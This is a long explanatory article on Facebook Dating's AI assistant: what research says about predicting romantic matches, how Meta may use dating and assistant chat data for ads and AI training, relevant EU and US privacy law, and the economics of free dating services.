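For particular desire, the results ranged from −4.6 to 1.3 percent. A negative figure means the model did worse than guessing the average for every couple. The researchers also used models trained on the 2005 students to predict the 2007 students' ratings. Predicted popularity had a correlation of 0.26 with actual popularity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For particular desire, the correlation was −0.06 for men and 0.02 for women.

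The models failed even though there was something to predict, since particular desire accounted for more of the differences in ratings than either choosiness or popularity. When Joel and colleagues gave the models what the students wrote right after each date, the models explained 16 to 29 percent of particular desire. The best predictor was a feeling of chemistry. The researchers also tested the method on artificial data in which certain traits appealed to certain people, and it found the pattern.

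*Romantic Matches Are Hard to Predict Before People Meet*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary for the public, quotes a statement that the shared experience of meeting someone "can't be predicted beforehand". In the paper itself, Joel and colleagues are more careful, allowing that researchers may not have found the right questions yet, or that attraction may depend on many tiny effects that only a study of many thousands of people would detect. Nearly all the students they studied were also about 19 or 20. Differences in age, background and religion would probably help to predict who likes whom in a more varied group.

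Particular desire also predicts what people do next. *Initial impressions of compatibility and mate value predict later dating* (Baxter, Maxwell and colleagues, 2022) followed people up after three speed-dating studies, one of which included an event for men seeking men. It compared how well a match's popularity and a person's particular desire for that match predicted what happened later. In the table, 1 means no association and higher numbers mean a stronger one.

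| What happened after the event | Match's popularity | Person's particular desire for the match |
|---|---|---|
| The person made contact | 1.92 | 1.56 |
| The two spent time together or corresponded | 1.15 | 1.43 |
| The person was still romantically interested | 2.45 | 1.75 |

Popularity better predicted who got a message and who stayed on people's minds, while particular desire better predicted who spent time together or corresponded. Those outcomes were also more likely if the other person felt the same way (1.47). A service that is good at finding popular people may therefore help more with first messages than with later contact.

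But Baxter and colleagues measured desire after the two people had met, so a service could use it only to choose later introductions. If the assistant asked Leila after each date whether there had been any chemistry, her answers might be more informative than another quiz beforehand. Meta hasn't announced such a feature.

### What people say they want

The assistant relies heavily on what people say they want in a request, a quiz or a remark it has saved. Psychologists call these stated preferences and compare them with revealed preferences, which they work out from people's reactions.

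*A Critical Review of the Literature* describes one way to measure preferences without relying on what people say they want. Five people rated 98 photographs for various traits, and participants then reported how attracted they were to each person pictured. If a participant was generally more attracted to people the raters thought intelligent, the researchers counted this as a preference for intelligence. A dating service can do the same with likes and passes. One weakness of the method is that people who look intelligent in a photo may not be.

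*A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) compared what 10,358 people in 43 countries said they wanted in a partner with how they felt about actual partners. People rated partners who fit their ideals more highly, but the effect was small. It was 0.19 across 35 traits, which corresponds to about 4 percent of the differences in how people rated their partners.

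Some of that effect has nothing to do with individual taste. Almost everybody wants a kind partner, so a kind person fits almost everybody's ideal. When the researchers allowed for shared ideals, the effect fell to 0.11. For single traits it averaged 0.04. If Leila says she wants an ambitious man, that is very weak evidence that ambition matters more to her than to other women.

People also misjudged some of their own preferences in consistent ways. Both men and women, especially women, cared more about attractiveness than they said. Women cared less about a partner's earning potential than they said, and men cared more. An assistant that relied on a woman's quiz answers would tend to give too much weight to income and too little to looks.

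One reason may be that some wishes are easier to put into words than others. *Relational Consensus and Gendered Differentiation*, a study of Chinese university students, makes this point about its own results. Students can readily say they want shared values or responsibility, but attraction may depend more on a person's voice, manner and conversation, which are hard to describe before meeting them. The students could also choose only three characteristics, so one they left out might still have been a minimum requirement. Meta's quizzes could have the same problem. Leila may refuse to date a smoker but never mention it, because no man she has dated smoked.

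Some evidence suggests that stated preferences matter more for basic facts. *Potentials-Attract or Likes-Attract in Human Mate Choice in China* compared what 590 couples said they wanted with the partners they had. The correlations were strongest for age, at 0.42 for women and 0.44 for men. For education they were 0.27 and 0.23, and for income only 0.12 and 0.24. Because these people were already in couples, some may have changed their stated preferences to fit their partner. People also often meet partners of a similar age at college or work, whatever they prefer.

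The Chinese results don't contradict those of Eastwick and colleagues, because one study measured whom people end up with and the other measured how much they like them. Somebody's stated age range may help predict whom they will consider without predicting well which of those people they will fall for. A sensible assistant would take Leila's age range and her wish for children seriously, and give much less weight to her request for a man who likes old films.

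### What predicts a lasting relationship

Finkel and colleagues thought it unlikely that a service that can't predict chemistry on a first date could still predict which couples will be happy years later. Many matching sites assumed that couples are happier when the partners are similar or have complementary traits, but the researchers found that both matter much less than people had long assumed. A site also can't predict how two people will change, what troubles they will face or how they will treat each other. The researchers expected any algorithm that uses information from before two people meet to explain only a very small part of long-term happiness.

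The largest relevant study is *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality* (Joel, Eastwick and colleagues, 2020), which combined 43 datasets from 29 laboratories, covering 11,196 couples. The original researchers had followed the couples for 14 months on average. Joel and colleagues again used random forests, this time to find which answers predicted how satisfied people were with their relationship.

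| Information used | Share of the differences in satisfaction at the start |
|---|---|
| The person's own view of the relationship | 45 percent |
| The partner's view of the relationship | 15 percent |
| The person's own traits and circumstances | 19 percent |
| The partner's traits and circumstances | 5 percent |

The most useful answers were about things like how committed the partner seemed, how much people appreciated their partner and how often the couple fought. A dating service has none of the information in the first two rows when it introduces two people, because they don't have a relationship yet.

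The last row is the most discouraging for a matchmaker. A service can choose the traits of Leila's partner, which explained only 5 percent of the differences in satisfaction, but not Leila's own, which explained 19 percent. The most reliable predictors among a person's own traits included satisfaction with life, depression and anxiety about close relationships. Adding the partner's traits to the person's own raised the figure only from 19 to 21 percent, so there was little sign that particular combinations of people did especially well.

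None of the information predicted well whose satisfaction would rise or fall during the studies. No model explained more than 5 percent of the variation in those changes.

The 45 percent partly reflects predicting satisfaction from satisfaction. Kim, Joel and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting relationship quality with itself?*, gave a wide range of relationship questionnaires to 3,439 Americans. Most of what the answers had in common came from a single factor, whether the person felt good or bad about the relationship overall. Someone who is happy may report a lot of affection and few fights without remembering either precisely. This overlap weakens the claim that appreciation or conflict explains happiness, but it doesn't make the partner's traits any more useful.

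The 2020 study included only people who were already in couples, which is a more serious limitation for judging Facebook Dating. The worst matches had probably never become couples. If a shared wish for children matters a great deal, couples who disagree about it may split up before researchers can study them, and the study would then underestimate the effect.

To test matchmaking properly, researchers would need to collect information before two people meet and then follow them for years. Joel and colleagues wrote in the 2017 paper that, to their knowledge, nobody had done this. Eastwick, Joel and colleagues did part of it in *Predicting Romantic Interest during Early Relationship Development* (2021). They followed 208 single people for seven months and collected 7,179 reports about 1,065 potential partners, most of whom never became anything more. Observing the stage between a first impression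 and a relationship took a lot of work, with each person giving an average of about 35 reports on five potential partners.

### Whether a dating platform can do better

Most of this research relied on questionnaires, whereas Meta can observe whom people like, pass on and write to, as well as what they follow on Facebook. Meta also has far more data. The 2017 study had about 1,000 couples in each group, too few to find the many tiny effects that Joel and colleagues thought possible. Facebook Dating's users also differ from one another much more than students on one campus do.

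The earlier test on the Chinese dating site Baihe partly supports this argument. Methods that used patterns of contact did better than one that compared people's attributes, so the patterns seem to contain information that profiles leave out. This makes the speed-dating results a poor guide to the limits of what a large platform can predict.

However, a platform can predict likes well without measuring compatibility. If all the men on a service had the same taste, half the women might be popular and get likes from 40 percent of the men who see them, and the other half from 10 percent. A model given only which women are popular would score 0.70 at predicting likes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If some men also liked almost everyone, a model that included this would score higher. CoupLink's high scores for predicting likes may come partly from differences in how popular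 people are and how readily they like others. Meta hasn't published any scores.

More data also can't make up for not knowing whether a match worked out. Meta can see that two people exchanged 200 messages and then stopped, but they may have moved to WhatsApp and fallen in love, or one of them may have lost interest. Someone who leaves the service may have found a partner or given up. Unless Meta asks users what happened, its models can only learn to produce more activity inside the app, such as messages.

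The most relevant recent experiment, CoupLink's test in the Tokyo region, increased likes but produced no clear change in matches and slightly reduced messaging. Sekiya and colleagues ran it from January 13 to 26, 2026, with a limit of 1.5 expected matches per person a day. The companies MiDATA and LINKBAL supported the work, and one of the researchers works at MiDATA.

The researchers treated the two comparison areas as a single region. With only one region on each side of the comparison, a local event could have affected any of the results, and the researchers describe their significance tests as suggestive. When they excluded the most extreme records, the fall in messaging disappeared, but messaging did not increase. They concluded that helping people get beyond the mutual like may require changes other than better ranking.

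This experiment changed who saw whom but gave the system no new personal information, so it doesn't test Meta's claim directly. It does show that a service with detailed records of behavior can increase likes without getting people to talk more.

In other recent work, Tomita and Yokoyama counted only simulated matches. They tested their methods on Japanese records and on data from a speed-dating experiment, and a different method performed best on each. Results from one group of daters may not hold for another, so the Japanese results may not apply to Facebook Dating.

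Extra information probably helps most when it rules out people who could never work as a couple. If one person wants children and the other doesn't, there is no need to predict whether they would be attracted to each other. Distance can also rule out a match, as can religion when it matters to both people. A quiz on relationship goals could therefore be more useful than one on lifestyle, even if people find it less fun. Someone's Instagram photos of a climbing wall seem less likely to help Meta predict whom they will love, although the photos may give another person a reason to write to them.

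Meta could check part of this without changing anything for users. It could train one model with Instagram activity and one without, then compare how well they predict long conversations after accounting for each person's popularity and choosiness. If the model with Instagram activity did no better, Meta would be learning from that activity who is popular and who is choosy, but not who suits whom.

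## How Meta may use dating data, and what the law allows

When you use Facebook Dating, you tell Meta which genders you want to meet, and often your religion, whether you want children and what went wrong with the last person you dated. Meta has made promises about this information since 2018, but the later ones are narrower, and Meta hasn't said which of its promises apply to the dating assistant.

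### Promises about dating data

Days after Zuckerberg announced Facebook Dating in May 2018, Facebook told the news site Recode that the service would carry no ads. According to Fortune (2018), the company also said it wouldn't target ads on Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp using people's dating profiles, what they did on the service or whom they looked for there.

Facebook went further at the US launch, ruling out the use of dating data for advertising, building or improving AI systems, or other business purposes in an email quoted in Consumer Reports' *How Private Is Your Online Dating Data?* (2019). The part about AI can't be literally true, because Dating's own ranking system is AI and learns from likes and messages. Facebook probably meant AI for other products.

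The wording was looser by March 2024, when Mozilla quoted the supplemental privacy policy that applies to Dating in addition to Meta's general one. Under that policy, Meta uses information "with special protections", such as religion and the genders a person is interested in, to suggest matches, improve Dating and keep it safe, but not to show ads. It uses other dating data for matching and "to personalize your experience in Facebook".

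Meta doesn't say in the quoted passages whether that experience includes ads, but its general policy mentions "a personalized experience to you, including ads". A job title or a favorite band has no special protection, so the 2024 wording could allow Meta to use such details to target ads, which the 2018 promise ruled out. That doesn't show that Meta does this, and Meta hasn't announced that it has dropped the older promise. It may also have changed the supplement since 2024.

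Dating data is hard to keep separate from other Facebook data, and location is one example. Consumer Reports noted that Dating encourages new users to share their phone's location, which is very valuable for targeting ads. Because Dating has no app of its own, users who agree give that permission to the whole Facebook app.

### Who sees the data and how long Meta keeps it

Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2025) took effect on December 16, 2025. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded a newer version that took effect on July 23, 2026. The table combines both versions of this general policy with the 2024 Dating supplement and the December 2026 announcement. "Unclear" means that Meta hasn't given a direct answer in any of these documents.

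| Data | Who sees it | How long Meta keeps it | Can the user delete it? | Does it feed ads? | Does it train generative AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile details | Other Dating users | No fixed period | Yes | Not details with special protections; otherwise unclear | Unclear |
| Likes and messages | The people who receive them | No fixed period | Unclear for single likes and messages | Unclear | Not on Meta's list |
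| Facebook and Instagram activity | Depends on the settings in each app | No fixed period | Much of it, in those apps | Yes | Public posts do |
| Assistant chats and memories | The user; unclear whether other people's searches draw on them | No fixed period | Users can change memories; unclear for chats | Probably, with exceptions | Probably |

Meta can see more than the second column shows. Software does most of the processing, but in some cases a person looks at the information, which Meta calls "manual review". Meta also hands over information in response to search warrants, court orders and subpoenas.

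Meta says it decides case by case how long to keep information, based on what it needs to run its products, obey the law or protect its interests. ConductAtlas' *Agentic AI Capabilities and AI Personalization* (2026) notes that the July version gives no retention period for conversations with AI features. Someone who tells the assistant about a divorce this winter can't find out whether Meta will still have the conversation in 2030.

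Meta is more specific about deletion. Under the policy Mozilla quoted, deleting an account or content may take up to 90 days after the request, and removing it from backups may take up to 90 more. If Leila made her request on January 1, copies could remain until about June 30, or longer if Meta had a legal reason to keep them. Mozilla also complained that it was unclear whether people in every country could get their data deleted.

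Users can withdraw consent for Meta to use some information without deleting their dating profile. Under the 2024 supplement, they could do this for religion by changing the field to "Prefer not to say". Dating can't suggest anyone without knowing which genders a user is interested in, so a person who didn't want Meta to process that information had to delete the profile.

Deleting a dating profile presumably doesn't delete Facebook and Instagram activity, since that belongs to the main accounts. If Leila removes baking from her suggested interests, she still follows the bakeries, and Meta can still show her ads for cake tins.

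Meta's December 2025 policy lists the content of messages among the information Meta uses to run and improve its products, "subject to applicable law", but not among the information it uses to personalize content and ads. In TooLongDidntRead's *Privacy Policy* (2026), a copy of the July version, the list for personalization includes metadata about messages, such as when someone sent them. The copy lacks the December 2025 policy's section for US residents, so the lists may differ because of the regions the versions cover rather than their dates.

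Metadata can be revealing even without the content of the messages. If two people write to each other every night for a month and then both stop opening Dating, they may well be a couple. Jeff Greenfield, co-founder of an advertising measurement firm, told Consumer Reports that advertisers might want to reach people who have just stopped using a dating app: "Maybe you start showing that person jewelry ads." Meta's 2018 promise would rule this out on Facebook, though the general policy alone would not.

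Meta says users can "review or change" what the assistant remembers, but it doesn't say whether changing a memory also deletes the conversation it came from. If Leila removed a note about her divorce, the chat in which she described it might stay on Meta's servers. If Meta had already used that chat to train a model, deleting the text wouldn't undo the training.

### Whether assistant chats affect ads

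On December 16, 2025, Meta began using people's voice and text conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and ads they see. *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta* (Meta, 2025) gives the example of someone who chats about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots. According to The Record's *Privacy advocates see risk in new Meta policy that uses AI chats*, users can opt out only by not using the AI.

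Meta didn't mention the dating assistant in that announcement, although it had launched the assistant nine days earlier. The wording is broad enough to include it. Meta wrote of "our generative AI features", and its privacy policy uses the term "AI at Meta". Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, explains that the term covers generative AI features across the company's products. Gizmodo's *Meta’s New Privacy Policy Opens Up AI Chats for Targeted Ads* lists examples including the Meta AI chatbot and the AI features on Ray-Ban smart glasses. Meta also called the tool the "Meta AI dating assistant" in a December 2026 post reproduced by WebWire.

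Meta's general policy probably applies to the Dating assistant. The best argument against this is that Dating has its own rules. A company's policy for one product often overrides its general one, and Facebook's 2018 promise covered what people look for on Dating, which is what they tell the assistant. But Facebook made that promise seven years before the assistant existed, and Meta hasn't repeated it for the assistant. Until Meta says otherwise, it is safer for users to assume that the general policy applies.

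The same reasoning applies to training. Meta says it uses conversations with AI at Meta to develop its AI, both for its own products and "for third parties". If the assistant is part of AI at Meta, that includes Leila's chats with it, regardless of what Facebook told Consumer Reports in 2019.

Meta wrote that the policy would start in "most regions". Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it wouldn't apply in the United Kingdom, South Korea or the European Union, "at least initially", and that Meta wouldn't use conversations from before December 16, 2025. These limits offer little protection to the assistant's users in the US and Canada, since anything they tell it now comes after that date.

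Meta also excludes some subjects. It says it doesn't show people ads based on conversations with Meta AI about these topics:

- religious views
- sexual orientation
- political views
- health
- racial or ethnic origin
- philosophical beliefs
- trade union membership.

A dating conversation can be very private without including any of the topics on Meta's list. Leila might say that she is divorced, wants a baby within two years and won't date a man who is in debt. She might describe her sex life, which isn't on the list, although European and Californian law protect it alongside sexual orientation. Meta also mentions only ads in its exclusion, so it hasn't ruled out using the listed topics to recommend posts or groups.

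Separating sensitive topics from others is difficult too. When a man asks for "a guy in Brooklyn who loves musicals", the request reveals both his sexual orientation and an interest in theater. Meta could ignore his orientation and show him ads for Broadway shows. But it could just as easily target him with ads for gay cruises based on other details, such as the names of bars he likes. Arielle Garcia of Check My Ads, which monitors the advertising industry, raised this problem of proxies with The Record. She gave the example of a chatbot that doesn't pass on a user's diabetes diagnosis but does signal that the user was discussing World Diabetes Day.

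Even a good filter would miss a lot of messages. Suppose a million people a day each send the assistant three messages, and one message in ten touches on an excluded topic. A filter that caught 99 percent of those 300,000 messages would miss 3,000 a day.

Meta also says it combines information, including AI chats, only across accounts that a person has added to the same Accounts Center. If Leila's Facebook and Instagram accounts are in separate Accounts Centers, her chats on Facebook shouldn't affect her ads on Instagram. Meta doesn't say whether connecting Instagram during Dating's setup adds it to the same Accounts Center. If it does, connecting Instagram to use four photos could also let Leila's conversations with the assistant affect her Instagram ads.

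### The claim that the assistant uses only visible information

Press reports in September 2025 were more reassuring about what the assistant uses to find people. Notebookcheck wrote that Meta "stresses" that it uses information already visible in profiles, not hidden behavioral data. SQ Magazine also attributed this claim to Meta, but Meta does not make it in its launch post.

The claim most likely comes from Neha Kumar, the product manager, who said that the assistant wasn't "pulling implied info". SQ Magazine also repeats Kumar's example of someone to bring home to the user's parents, which isn't in the launch post either, so it probably drew on Kumar's interview or on another outlet's account of it. The claim seems to rest on Kumar's short remark, which other outlets presented as something closer to company policy.

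The remark is also hard to reconcile with Meta's system card, which lists Facebook activity as a ranking signal. Both could be true if the assistant searches visible profiles and a separate system ranks people in ordinary browsing, but not if the assistant also uses that system to order its search results.

The December update complicates the claim further. When Meta suggests baking because Leila followed several bakeries on Instagram, and she leaves it on her list, that activity becomes profile information. Even an assistant that searched only profiles would then be using it. This is fairly harmless as long as she reads the list before accepting it. The assistant's memory is a clearer exception, because what Leila tells it in a chat isn't visible on anyone's profile.

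Information may also come from outside Meta. eWeek's *Meta AI Expands Use of Business-Shared Data for Personalized Responses* (2026) reports that from July 2026, Meta could use data from other businesses, such as purchase records, to personalize Meta AI's answers as well as ads. The change covers the US and several other countries. Meta hasn't said whether it also applies to the dating assistant's suggestions.

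### Privacy law in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include health, religion, ethnic origin, and a person's sex life or sexual orientation. A company may not process such data unless an exception applies. For a dating service, the obvious exception is the user's explicit consent to processing for a stated purpose.

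Nearly every dating profile contains data of this kind, because a user's own gender and the genders they want to meet usually reveal their orientation. Consent to use that information for matching doesn't cover using it for ads. In a case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in October 2024 that his having spoken publicly about being gay didn't entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation, collected outside its platform, for personalized advertising. The court also ruled that a social network can't use all the personal data it has for ads without limits on time or type of data.

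European rules have delayed Facebook Dating once. Facebook planned to launch it in Europe on February 13, 2020. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is Facebook's main privacy regulator in Europe because the company's European headquarters is in Dublin. The Commission said that it first heard of the plan on February 3 and that Facebook hadn't supplied its data protection impact assessment, a company's review of the risks of a new use of data. Officials inspected the Dublin office on February 10 and collected documents, and Facebook postponed the launch.

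The service arrived in Europe that October. All Global News' *Facebook Dating Launches in Europe* lists changes that the Irish regulator confirmed. Facebook made it easier to see that users could decline to give their religion. It made clear during sign-up that Dating was a Facebook product under Facebook's terms and data policy. It also clarified that it wouldn't use special category data for advertising. These were improvements, but small ones for an eight-month delay, and they didn't prevent Facebook from using ordinary activity for matching.

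The Digital Markets Act, a newer EU law for the largest technology companies, requires them to get a user's consent before combining personal data from one of their main services with data from their other services. Users who refuse must still get an equivalent service, even if it is less personalized, and the company may ask them again only once a year. In April 2025, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for breaking this rule by making users choose between letting it combine their data for ads and paying for a subscription.

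*Meta's Consumer Profiling Techniques* (Meta, 2024) lists the services the law designates: Facebook, Messenger, Marketplace, Instagram, WhatsApp and Meta's advertising business. It does not list Dating. If Dating counts as part of Facebook, using Facebook activity to suggest matches may not combine data from two services. If it counts as a separate service, Meta needs consent. Instagram is designated separately from Facebook, so using Leila's Instagram activity to suggest interests on Dating combines data from two services either way. In the EU, she should therefore be able to refuse and still use Dating.

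Meta says in the same document that people in the EU can choose how to manage their experience across its services, but it doesn't describe a choice for Dating. A button for skipping the Instagram step might not be enough, since Meta could still suggest interests from accounts that were already linked.

### Privacy law in the United States

American users, who have the assistant, depend largely on state law. California's privacy law and Meta's *United States Regional Privacy Notice* both define information about sex life or sexual orientation as sensitive. Californians can ask a company what it holds about them, have it deleted, and limit the use of sensitive information to certain purposes, such as providing the service they asked for. But the company doesn't need permission before using sensitive information, so users who object have to find the setting that limits its use.

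The Californian definition treats the contents of someone's mail, email and text messages as sensitive "unless the business is the intended recipient". Omar is the intended recipient of Leila's messages to him, but Meta is arguably the intended recipient of what she writes to the assistant. Her chat with the assistant could therefore have less protection than the same words sent to a match, although anything in it about her sex life, health or religion may still count as sensitive.

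Other states, including Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia, require a company to get consent before processing sensitive data, which includes sexual orientation in all three. Maryland's stricter law allows companies to collect and use sensitive data only where strictly necessary for a product the person has requested, and bans selling it. Matching people by gender would clearly pass that test, but using what they tell a dating assistant to choose ads would be much harder to justify.

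State officials usually enforce these laws, and people generally can't sue over misuse of their data. Illinois is an exception for face recognition. It requires companies to get written consent before scanning the geometry of someone's face, and residents can sue over violations. Facebook paid $650 million to settle such a case in 2021, which may be a reason for Meta to be careful about analyzing faces in dating photos.

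The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break their privacy promises. In October 2025, 36 privacy, consumer and civil rights groups asked it to investigate Meta's policy on AI chats and suspend the related advertising. Gizmodo reported early in 2026 that it was still unclear whether the Commission would act.

### Meta's record and its answer to critics

The groups could point to a precedent from 2019, when the same Commission ordered Facebook to pay $5 billion after alleging that the company had deceived users about their control over their information. One allegation was that Facebook had taken phone numbers people provided to secure their accounts and used them for advertising. Critics fear that the company will similarly use information people give Dating for other purposes.

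Mozilla's review lists many other cases, including a €390 million fine in January 2023 over ad targeting and a leak of data on about 533 million users that came to light in 2021. Mozilla also cites a 2019 Bloomberg report, which Facebook confirmed, that the company had hired contractors to transcribe audio people sent through Messenger. That report is relevant to anyone who plans to use the assistant's voice conversations, because Meta's current policy still allows human review and Meta hasn't said whether people will listen to recordings from Dating.

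None of these cases concerned Facebook Dating, and they don't show that Meta has broken its promises about Dating. Mozilla judged that Dating met its minimum security standards, though it rated Meta's record as bad. But users can't inspect how Meta handles their data, so Meta's past conduct is one of the few things they can judge it by.

Hayden Davis of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, told The Record that advertising gives Meta a direct financial reason to design AI that gets people to reveal more. The worry applies strongly to a dating assistant, because matching people involves asking them personal questions. A quiz about relationship goals helps to find a partner, but the answers could also be useful to advertisers, and the user can't tell from the questions which purpose Meta had in mind.

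Meta declined to answer the critics and referred The Record to its original post, where it stresses user control. People can adjust the ads and posts they see through Ads Preferences and feed settings, and they can choose whether to type or speak. Meta says it uses the microphone only with permission and while someone is using a feature that needs it, and that a light shows when the microphone is on. Dating users also have the memory page and the editable list of interests.

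These controls are useful, but most of them change what users see without limiting what Meta collects. Leila can hide ads for wedding venues, but that doesn't stop Meta from using the conversation that led to them. Meta could address much of the criticism by offering a single switch that keeps everything from Dating out of ads and AI training, or by stating that the 2018 promise covers the assistant.

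### People who didn't write the request

The controls also belong mostly to the person using the assistant, but it handles information about other people too. If Leila tells it that her date with Omar went badly because he had just left rehab, Meta then holds information about Omar's health that he never gave it. Naidu notes that Meta's policy covers what other people tell its AI about a user, and Meta's wording refers to information "you or others" exchange with the AI.

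Meta doesn't say whether it would connect Leila's remark with Omar's account, though that would be easy if she made the remark while looking at his profile. Meta's pledge about sensitive topics may not help him, because it concerns ads shown to the people having the conversation.

Omar can't see Leila's memory page. In Europe he could ask Meta for the personal data it holds about him, but he would need some reason to suspect that the remark existed. Giving him a copy might also expose what Leila thought she was saying in confidence, so Meta would have to weigh his right to know against her privacy. Meta could avoid the problem most simply by not saving remarks about identifiable people.

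Searches create a different problem for candidates, because a religion they have chosen not to disclose can be inferred from the rest of their profile. Suppose Samira has set her religion to "Prefer not to say", but her bio mentions cooking for Eid. If a man asks the assistant for a Muslim woman, a search by meaning finds her through her bio, even though she has withdrawn consent for the religion field.

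This could be unlawful in the EU even if the conclusion was wrong. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court of Justice held that the ban on processing special categories of data applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. The ban has an exception for information that people have clearly made public themselves, but it probably wouldn't apply here because Samira wrote her bio for other people on Facebook Dating.

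On the other hand, Samira may want people to read her bio, and a man scrolling through profiles could draw the same conclusion. But the assistant can go through every available profile in seconds and pick out the women who seem to be Muslim. The man asking could be looking for a wife or for someone to harass.

Samira also can't see which requests led the assistant to suggest her or leave her out. Meta could let people appear in ordinary browsing but stay out of the assistant's searches, or let them limit those searches to fields they have filled in, but it hasn't announced either option. If she doesn't want the assistant to find her by her religion, she has to take the mention of Eid out of her bio.

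## Why Meta keeps the service free, and how rival apps use AI

Tinder, Hinge and Bumble sell subscriptions and extras, but everything on Facebook Dating is free. In WebWire's copy of Meta's December announcement, the last section is headed "Free, and Staying Free". Meta promises there not to put its best features or most relevant matches behind a paywall, but doesn't explain what it gains from keeping the service free.

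### How many people use it

In late 2025, Meta disclosed that about 21.5 million people used Facebook Dating each day across 52 countries, according to Global Dating Insights' *Facebook Dating Reaches 21.5 Million Daily Users Across 52 Markets*. About 1.77 million of them were Americans aged 18 to 29. TechCrunch's *Wait, people actually use Facebook Dating?* (2025) compared Meta's numbers with estimates for rival apps from Sensor Tower, an app analytics firm.

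| Service | Users | Measure | Ages | Place | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Dating | 21.5 million | Daily | All adults | 52 countries | Late 2025 |
| Facebook Dating | 1.77 million | Daily | 18–29 | US | Late 2025 |
| Facebook Dating | More than 6.5 million | Daily | All adults | US | December 2026 |
| Tinder | 7.3 million | "Active" | All adults | US | Summer 2025 |
| Hinge | 4.4 million | "Active" | All adults | US | Summer 2025 |
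| Bumble | 3.6 million | "Active" | All adults | US | Summer 2025 |

The 6.5 million figure is the least certain. KBY Technologies took it from WinBuzzer, which credits Meta, but it isn't in Meta's announcement. WinBuzzer also cites a Bloomberg report on the update, so Meta may have given the number to Bloomberg. The number is at least plausible, since it would put about 30 percent of the 2025 worldwide total in the US.

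The user figures for the three rivals can be compared with one another but not with Facebook Dating's, because none of Facebook Dating's figures matches theirs on all four of period, country, age group and measure. Tinder had about twice as many American users as Bumble in the summer of 2025.

The comparison depends mostly on whether Sensor Tower's figures are monthly or daily. Analysts often count monthly users, including people who opened the app only once. If the figures are monthly and a third of Tinder's users open it on a typical day, Tinder had about 2.4 million daily users in the US in 2025, far fewer than the 6.5 million reported for Facebook Dating in late 2026. If the figures are daily, Tinder had more users than Facebook Dating.

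Several publications have mixed these numbers up. FutureParty's *Facebook Finds Fresh Relevance With Its Dating Feature* calls Facebook Dating the most popular dating platform in the US and cites its 21 million daily users, most of whom are probably in other countries. DatingNews understates US use by giving 1.77 million as the total number of daily users there, without mentioning the figure's age limit, and calls the user base "modest".

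News coverage also loses track of when figures were announced. TechCrunch wrote in November 2025 that Facebook had announced a 24 percent rise in young adults' daily conversations "last year", meaning 2024. Global Dating Insights puts the same rise next to the 2025 user numbers, as if it were current.

### What Meta gains

Facebook said in 2018 that Dating would carry no ads. In the December 2026 announcement, Meta rules out charges but doesn't mention advertising. FutureParty calls the service "ad-supported", which could mean that dating pages show ads or just that ads elsewhere on Facebook pay for it. Global Dating Insights points out that Meta hasn't disclosed how it makes money from Dating. The 2018 statement is still the most direct evidence, so Dating itself probably has no ads.

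Meta can profit from Dating without putting ads in it. The service is inside the Facebook app, so Leila has to open Facebook to read a message from Omar. She may then look at her Feed, where Meta sells ads. Fortune gave this explanation when Dating launched in the US in 2019, saying that single people who joined would spend more time on Facebook. EMARKETER, a market research company, makes a similar argument in *Meta’s free dating feature is quietly becoming an ad attention engine*.

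Young users are especially valuable to Meta because Facebook has had trouble keeping them, as the company has acknowledged. A 23-year-old who posts on Instagram but never looks at Facebook has little reason to open it until they get a new match.

### Whether a free service has better incentives

A common argument for free dating services is that a subscription app loses customers when it succeeds, because couples who meet on it delete the app and stop paying. Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, gets most of its revenue from paying users, as Lu reports in *Tinder’s paying users just keep running for the exits*.

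But people also cancel because they have given up. If a share s of customers find a partner each month and a share g give up, a customer stays for an average of

1 / (s + g)

months. The table applies this to an imaginary app that costs $20 a month.

| | Find a partner each month | Give up each month | Average stay | Revenue per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives up, ordinary matching | 5% | 0% | 20 months | $400 |
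| Nobody gives up, better matching | 10% | 0% | 10 months | $200 |
| Many give up, ordinary matching | 5% | 10% | 6.7 months | $133 |
| Many give up, better matching | 7% | 6% | 7.7 months | $154 |

In the first two rows, matching people better halves the company's revenue per customer. In the last two, it raises revenue, because the people who no longer give up outnumber the extra people who find a partner. Couples may also recommend the app to their friends. A subscription company therefore doesn't always profit from keeping people single, and has the least reason to do so when many customers are leaving unhappy.

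Meta can also have an incentive to keep people looking for dates, but a weaker one. Suppose it earns $5 a month from the ads Leila sees on Facebook, and her visits to Dating raise that to $6. If she meets someone and stops using Dating, she will probably keep using Facebook, perhaps to post pictures of the two of them, so Meta would lose only $1 a month, while the subscription app would lose its whole $20.

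The way Meta reports its success could make this worse. If 100,000 people join each month and stay for ten months on average, the service has about a million users at a time. If they need 20 months to find someone, it has two million. A manager judged on daily users would then look twice as successful, although the service had become worse at helping people find partners. Meta has published daily users and a rise in matches, but not how many people find a partner or how long it takes them.

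Keeping Facebook Dating free does remove the incentive to hold back the best candidates until people pay. TechCrunch's example is Standouts, which Hinge introduced in December 2020. The feature puts some of the most sought-after profiles in a separate feed, where users can show interest only by sending a "rose". Hinge gives users one free rose a week and sells more.

Limiting roses can make sense, because people can use a scarce rose to show that they are serious. Soohyung Lee and Muriel Niederle tested this on a Korean dating site in *Propose with a Rose?* (2015). They gave participants a few virtual roses to attach to their requests for a date, and people accepted requests with a rose about 20 percent more often. The roses in the experiment were free, so Facebook Dating could also limit roses without selling them.

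### Swipe fatigue

Meta intended its 2025 features to relieve swipe fatigue. The best-known evidence for this fatigue is a 2024 Forbes Health survey of 1,000 Americans who had used a dating app in the past year. About 78 percent said the apps left them emotionally, mentally or physically exhausted at least sometimes. On average, they spent more than 50 minutes a day on the apps.

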